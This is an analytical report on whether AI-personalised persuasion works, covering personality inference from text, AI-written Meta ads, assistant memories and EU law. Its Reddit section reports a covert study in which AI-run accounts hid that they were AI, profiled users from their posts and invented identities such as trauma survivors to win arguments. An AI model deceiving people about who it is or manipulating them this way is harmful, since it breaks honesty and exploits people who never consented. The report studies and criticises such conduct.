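The highest correlations come from models trained on people's questionnaire scores. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) prompted three models to rate people from interviews about recent experiences, and no correlation exceeded 0.25. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the same 518 interviews and tested it on the rest. In the better of two training runs, the correlation reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness. Openness remained hard to predict, and the results for extraversion differed between runs.

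The 0.72 may overstate how well the model would do with other people. With only about 104 people in the test set, the interval is roughly 0.61 to 0.80. The interviews came from five separate studies of groups such as firefighters, students and patients with multiple sclerosis, and the questions differed between studies. If the groups also differed in average conscientiousness, the model could have improved its predictions by recognising which group a person belonged to, without learning much about personality.

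Another 2026 study found more encouraging results for models without special training. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models rate people from spoken streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' ratings matched people's self-ratings about as well as, or better than, friends' and relatives' ratings typically do. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind* reports that AI may understand people better than their family and friends do, but adds further down that the study did not test this directly. The comparison relied on figures from earlier research, and the sample was small, at just over 160 people. Few persuaders also have access to someone's private diary.

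In a study that researchers in Mainz published in November 2026, ten people and six chatbots judged personality from self-descriptions by 70 people and seven language models (Mainz University, *Chatbots with personality?*). Both groups of judges could infer personality traits to some extent, but the chatbots tended to rate the human writers higher on openness and self-esteem than the human judges did. A persuader who used the chatbots' ratings without correcting them would send too many people the message meant for those high in openness. The writers were answering questions about their interests, hopes and reactions to stress, so their texts probably revealed more about personality than ordinary posts do.

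### What a correlation means for one person

A correlation of 0.3 is useful for research on large groups but says little about an individual. It explains 9% of the variation in a trait, and predictions from it have errors only about 5% smaller than if the persuader had assumed that everyone was average. The formula used earlier for guessing moral values from ideology converts each correlation into the chance of correctly placing someone above or below average:

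| Text | Correlation | Correct placements |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook posts, GPT-4 | 0.31 (average) | 60% |
| Facebook posts, GPT-4o and Gemini combined | 0.25 (average) | 58% |
| Natural conversation with a chatbot | 0.22 (average) | 57% |
| Conversation meant to draw out personality | 0.44 (average) | 65% |
| Interviews, prompting only | 0.25 (best trait) | 58% |
| Interviews, fine-tuned model | 0.72 (best trait) | 75% |

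In the made-up example of types X and Y, a tailoring system had to identify people's types correctly two-thirds of the time to match the best generic message. That requires a correlation of 0.5, which only the fine-tuned model reached. Most of the other methods are not much better than random guessing.

A persuader does not have to tailor messages for everyone, though. If predicted and actual scores correlate at 0.3, about 71% of the people in the top tenth of predicted scores are above average on the trait. The persuader could send that tenth a tailored message and everyone else the generic one, but this would limit tailoring to a small part of the audience.

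Matching effects are also weaker when traits are inferred from text than when they are measured by questionnaire. In the larger iPhone experiment by Matz and colleagues, the slope for extraversion was 0.29. GPT-4's ratings of extraversion from Facebook posts correlated at 0.32 with people's own scores. If those ratings predict preferences only through the trait, the slope falls to 0.29 × 0.32, or about 0.09.

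### AI-written advertisements on Meta's platforms

Once a persuader has a profile and a message, a platform often decides who sees the message. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* by running AI-written advertisements on Meta's platforms. They tailored the advertisements to gender or age, so their results do not test whether matching someone's personality works.

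The advertisements promoted a travel article in *The Guardian* to four audiences in the UK. Each audience saw five versions, which ran for three days at €20 a day. One had only a picture and one had generic text. Of the other three, one used a tone meant to suit the audience, one added themes meant to interest it, and one emphasised parts of the article that it might like. For older adults, an added theme could be nostalgia. The table shows the percentage of people reached who reacted, such as by liking, sharing or commenting.

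| Version | Women | Men | Aged 18–24 | Aged 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 26 | 21 | 24 | 13 |
| Generic text | 21 | 22 | 20 | 19 |
| Tailored tone | 27 | 20 | 26 | 14 |
| Added themes | 26 | 24 | 22 | 20 |
| Different emphasis | 25 | 21 | 21 | 19 |

No kind of personalisation significantly increased engagement overall, and the tailored tone significantly reduced it among older adults. But each version reached only about 480 to 820 people, so comparing two versions could reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more. Pooling the published figures gives 22.0% engagement for personalised texts and 20.6% for generic ones. The interval for this 1.4-point gain runs from about −0.5 to 3.2, so personalisation could have increased engagement by as much as 16% in relative terms, or not at all.

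The tailored tone also did 6 points better than the generic text among women and among young adults. Either difference would be significant if tested alone, but the table has 12 such comparisons, so one or two could look significant by chance.

As in the Facebook experiments of 2017, differences in engagement may partly reflect which users Meta's delivery system showed each version to. El Fraihi and colleagues acknowledge this and present their results as what an advertiser would experience, not as the effect of the text on any one person. Personalisation did usually lower the advertiser's cost per reaction. Among young adults, a reaction cost €0.10 with the tailored tone and €0.13 with the generic text.

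The researchers also surveyed 800 people, 200 from each group, showing them the four versions with text. Men, women and young adults most often chose the generic text as the most appealing and as the one they would be most likely to engage with. About 42% of women found it the most appealing, but in the live test it had the lowest engagement rate among women and among young adults. Older adults thought the tailored tone would appeal most to people like them, although it had reduced engagement in their age group.

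This is a reason for caution about relying on ratings, but the two tests also differed. Survey participants compared four texts side by side, while Facebook users saw one in passing and may barely have read it. In three of the four groups, the picture alone did about as well as most of the texts. Liking an advertisement for a travel article is also very different from changing one's mind about a policy.

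### Who sees a tailored advertisement

Personalisation had a clearer effect on who saw the advertisements. In a separate test, El Fraihi and colleagues set no target audience and let Meta's system choose who saw them. With a picture and no text, 62.7% of the people reached were men. When the text had a tone meant for women, the share of men fell to 54.4%. Text that emphasised parts of the article likely to appeal to young people raised the share aged 18 to 24 from 40.9% to 49.1%.

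These are the largest shifts towards an intended audience. The article's summary describes them as "up to 8%", but they are percentage points. The share of women rose from 37.3% to 45.6%, a relative increase of about 22%.

Tailoring the text to older adults reduced their share of the audience. People aged 55 and over made up 14.1% of those who saw the picture alone, but only about 8% of those who saw a version with a tone or themes meant for them. The researchers suggest that Meta's system did not associate the article with older people, and that the tailored text made the article look less relevant to users in general.

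All of this evidence comes from one article on Meta's platforms, and Meta changes its system often. Still, it suggests that tailoring a message can change who receives it, even if it does not persuade them any better. An experiment that assigns messages at random cannot detect this effect, because the platform no longer chooses who sees each message.

### Covert replies on Reddit

A team at the University of Zurich tested personalised arguments on users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, who did not know they were in an experiment. Users of the forum post an opinion, others argue against it, and the original poster awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, the team used AI-run accounts to post arguments there without disclosing that AI ran them.

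The team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three randomly assigned conditions. In the generic condition, models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from up to 100 of the person's earlier posts and comments. In the third, the arguments came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on past replies that had earned deltas. In every condition, the system generated 16 candidate replies, and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament.

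| Source of the reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Fine-tuned on successful replies | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Personalisation raised the rate of earning a delta by 1.2 percentage points, which is an increase of about 9% in the odds. The study had only 478 observations. If the three groups were about equal in size, the interval on that 9% runs from roughly −39% to +94%. The result is therefore compatible with both no benefit and the 49% increase that Salvi and colleagues estimated in their debates. Reliably detecting a 1.2-point difference would take nearly 16,000 posts in each group.

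The inferred facts may also have added little because posters had already explained their opinions and reasons. The team inferred no personality traits or moral values, so this was another test of demographic personalisation.

The fine-tuned model did about half as well as the generic one. This fits the British experiments, in which imitating successful conversations had little benefit. But fine-tuning was not the only difference, because the generic and personalised replies came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, while the fine-tuned replies came from GPT-4o alone.

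The comparison with humans needs even more caution. The human figure covers every direct reply to a post, including careless ones, whereas the AI replies had won a tournament. The team also commented on 1,061 posts but dropped more than half because the posts later disappeared. The accounts also lied about who they were. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, found that 43% of the 1,532 comments they analysed claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal history of trauma. Part of the replies' success may have come from invented experience, which an honest chatbot could not use.

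The experiment broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, and nobody had consented to take part or to have a model profile them. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the moderators complained that the researchers had later added personalisation without further ethical review. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended, and the moderators told users on April 26, 2025.

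In a response quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators replied that researchers could study manipulation without experimenting on people who had not agreed to it. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team withdrew its preprint and decided not to publish the results. The figures therefore come from a short summary of a study that never went through peer review.

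### Attention and competing messages

Some researchers expect the effects to be smaller in the real world than in experiments, mainly because paid participants read what they are given. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* divides persuasion into getting voters to engage with a message and changing their minds once they do. Most experiments measure only the second step.

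A rough calculation shows how much a chatbot's overall effect depends on how many people talk to it. If a chatbot moves the people who talk to it by 10 points, but only one voter in 50 talks to it, the average effect on all voters is 0.2 points. A video that moves viewers by 1 point but reaches half of all voters has an average effect of 0.5 points. If personal data made the chatbot 0.43 points more persuasive, as in the British experiments, its average effect would rise by less than 0.01 points, while doubling the share of voters who talk to it would add 0.2 points.

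Tailoring might therefore help more with getting attention than with winning arguments. The Meta experiment tested something close to this and found no clear gain in engagement, but it did not rule out a gain large enough to matter to an advertiser.

Competition could reduce the effects further. In most of the experiments on attitude change, people heard only one side. During an election, voters also hear from opponents, journalists and friends. If both sides tailor their messages equally well, some of the gains will cancel out. A side with better data or more money could still benefit, and so could anyone arguing about a subject that nobody else is discussing.

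### Assistants with long personal histories

The problem of attention largely disappears if the persuader is an assistant that people already use every day. It may also have far more information about them than any experimental chatbot had. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 80 ChatGPT users donated their data, which contained 2,050 "memories" that ChatGPT had saved for use in later conversations. ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without an explicit request. More than a quarter of the memories contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in major career decisions.

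"Psychological information" here includes desires, plans and knowledge as well as emotions, so many of these entries are nothing like a personality profile. They may be more useful for persuasion than a profile would be, since someone's fear about a career change, unlike a neuroticism score, suggests a specific argument. The data also come from an older system. InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a more advanced form of memory in January 2026, and that users can switch memory off.

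In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), people disclosed, and a model correctly inferred, an average of about 7 out of 21 personal attributes in a single chat about mental health. These included current or past mental health conditions in 95% of cases. People naturally reveal more of this kind of information in such chats than in everyday requests, such as asking for a recipe.

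However, having the information does not make an assistant persuasive. Personal data added little persuasion in the British experiments and did not increase over-reliance in the five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues. But five days is short compared with a year of daily use, and neither team gave a persuader months of someone's real conversations. The concern about assistants rests on how much they know and how often people use them, but no one has yet directly measured how much that knowledge adds to persuasion.

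### What EU law allows

The European Union regulates political targeting and AI manipulation separately. Regulation 2024/900, on political advertising, has applied in full since October 10, 2025. Under it, advertisers may use personal data to target political advertisements online only if they collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. They may not profile people using special categories of data, which include political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, ethnic origin and health. They must also tell viewers how they targeted an advertisement, including whether they used AI to do so.

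Big Five traits are not on the list of special categories, so the regulation does not ban personality targeting outright. A party could in principle ask supporters to complete a personality questionnaire and, with their explicit consent, use the scores to choose which advertisements to show them. But it could not buy a file of strangers' Facebook likes and infer their openness from it, which is what Cambridge Analytica's critics feared. Moral values are a harder case, because a moral profile may reveal someone's philosophical or political beliefs. The ban would also cover most of the demographic profiles in the American experiments, because they included party or ethnicity.

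These rules cover political advertisements directed at particular people. Ordinary commercial advertising falls under the EU's general data protection and consumer laws instead. It is less clear how the rules apply to a general-purpose assistant that adjusts its arguments while someone talks to it about politics.

The AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since February 2, 2025, and extends beyond politics. Jaidka and Ahmed summarise it as a ban on purposefully manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and impair informed decisions. The Act also covers subliminal and deceptive techniques. A technique is banned only if it leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation,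 but it does not list personality traits such as anxiety or agreeableness. This ban also applies only where significant harm is likely.

Tailoring an honest argument to someone's personality is therefore not in itself illegal under the AI Act. A chatbot that poses as a trauma counsellor to win an argument is clearly deceptive, but whoever enforces the ban would still have to show that the deception distorted someone's decision and was likely to cause significant harm. That would be difficult if the chatbot moved people only a few points on an opinion scale, even if it moved millions of them.
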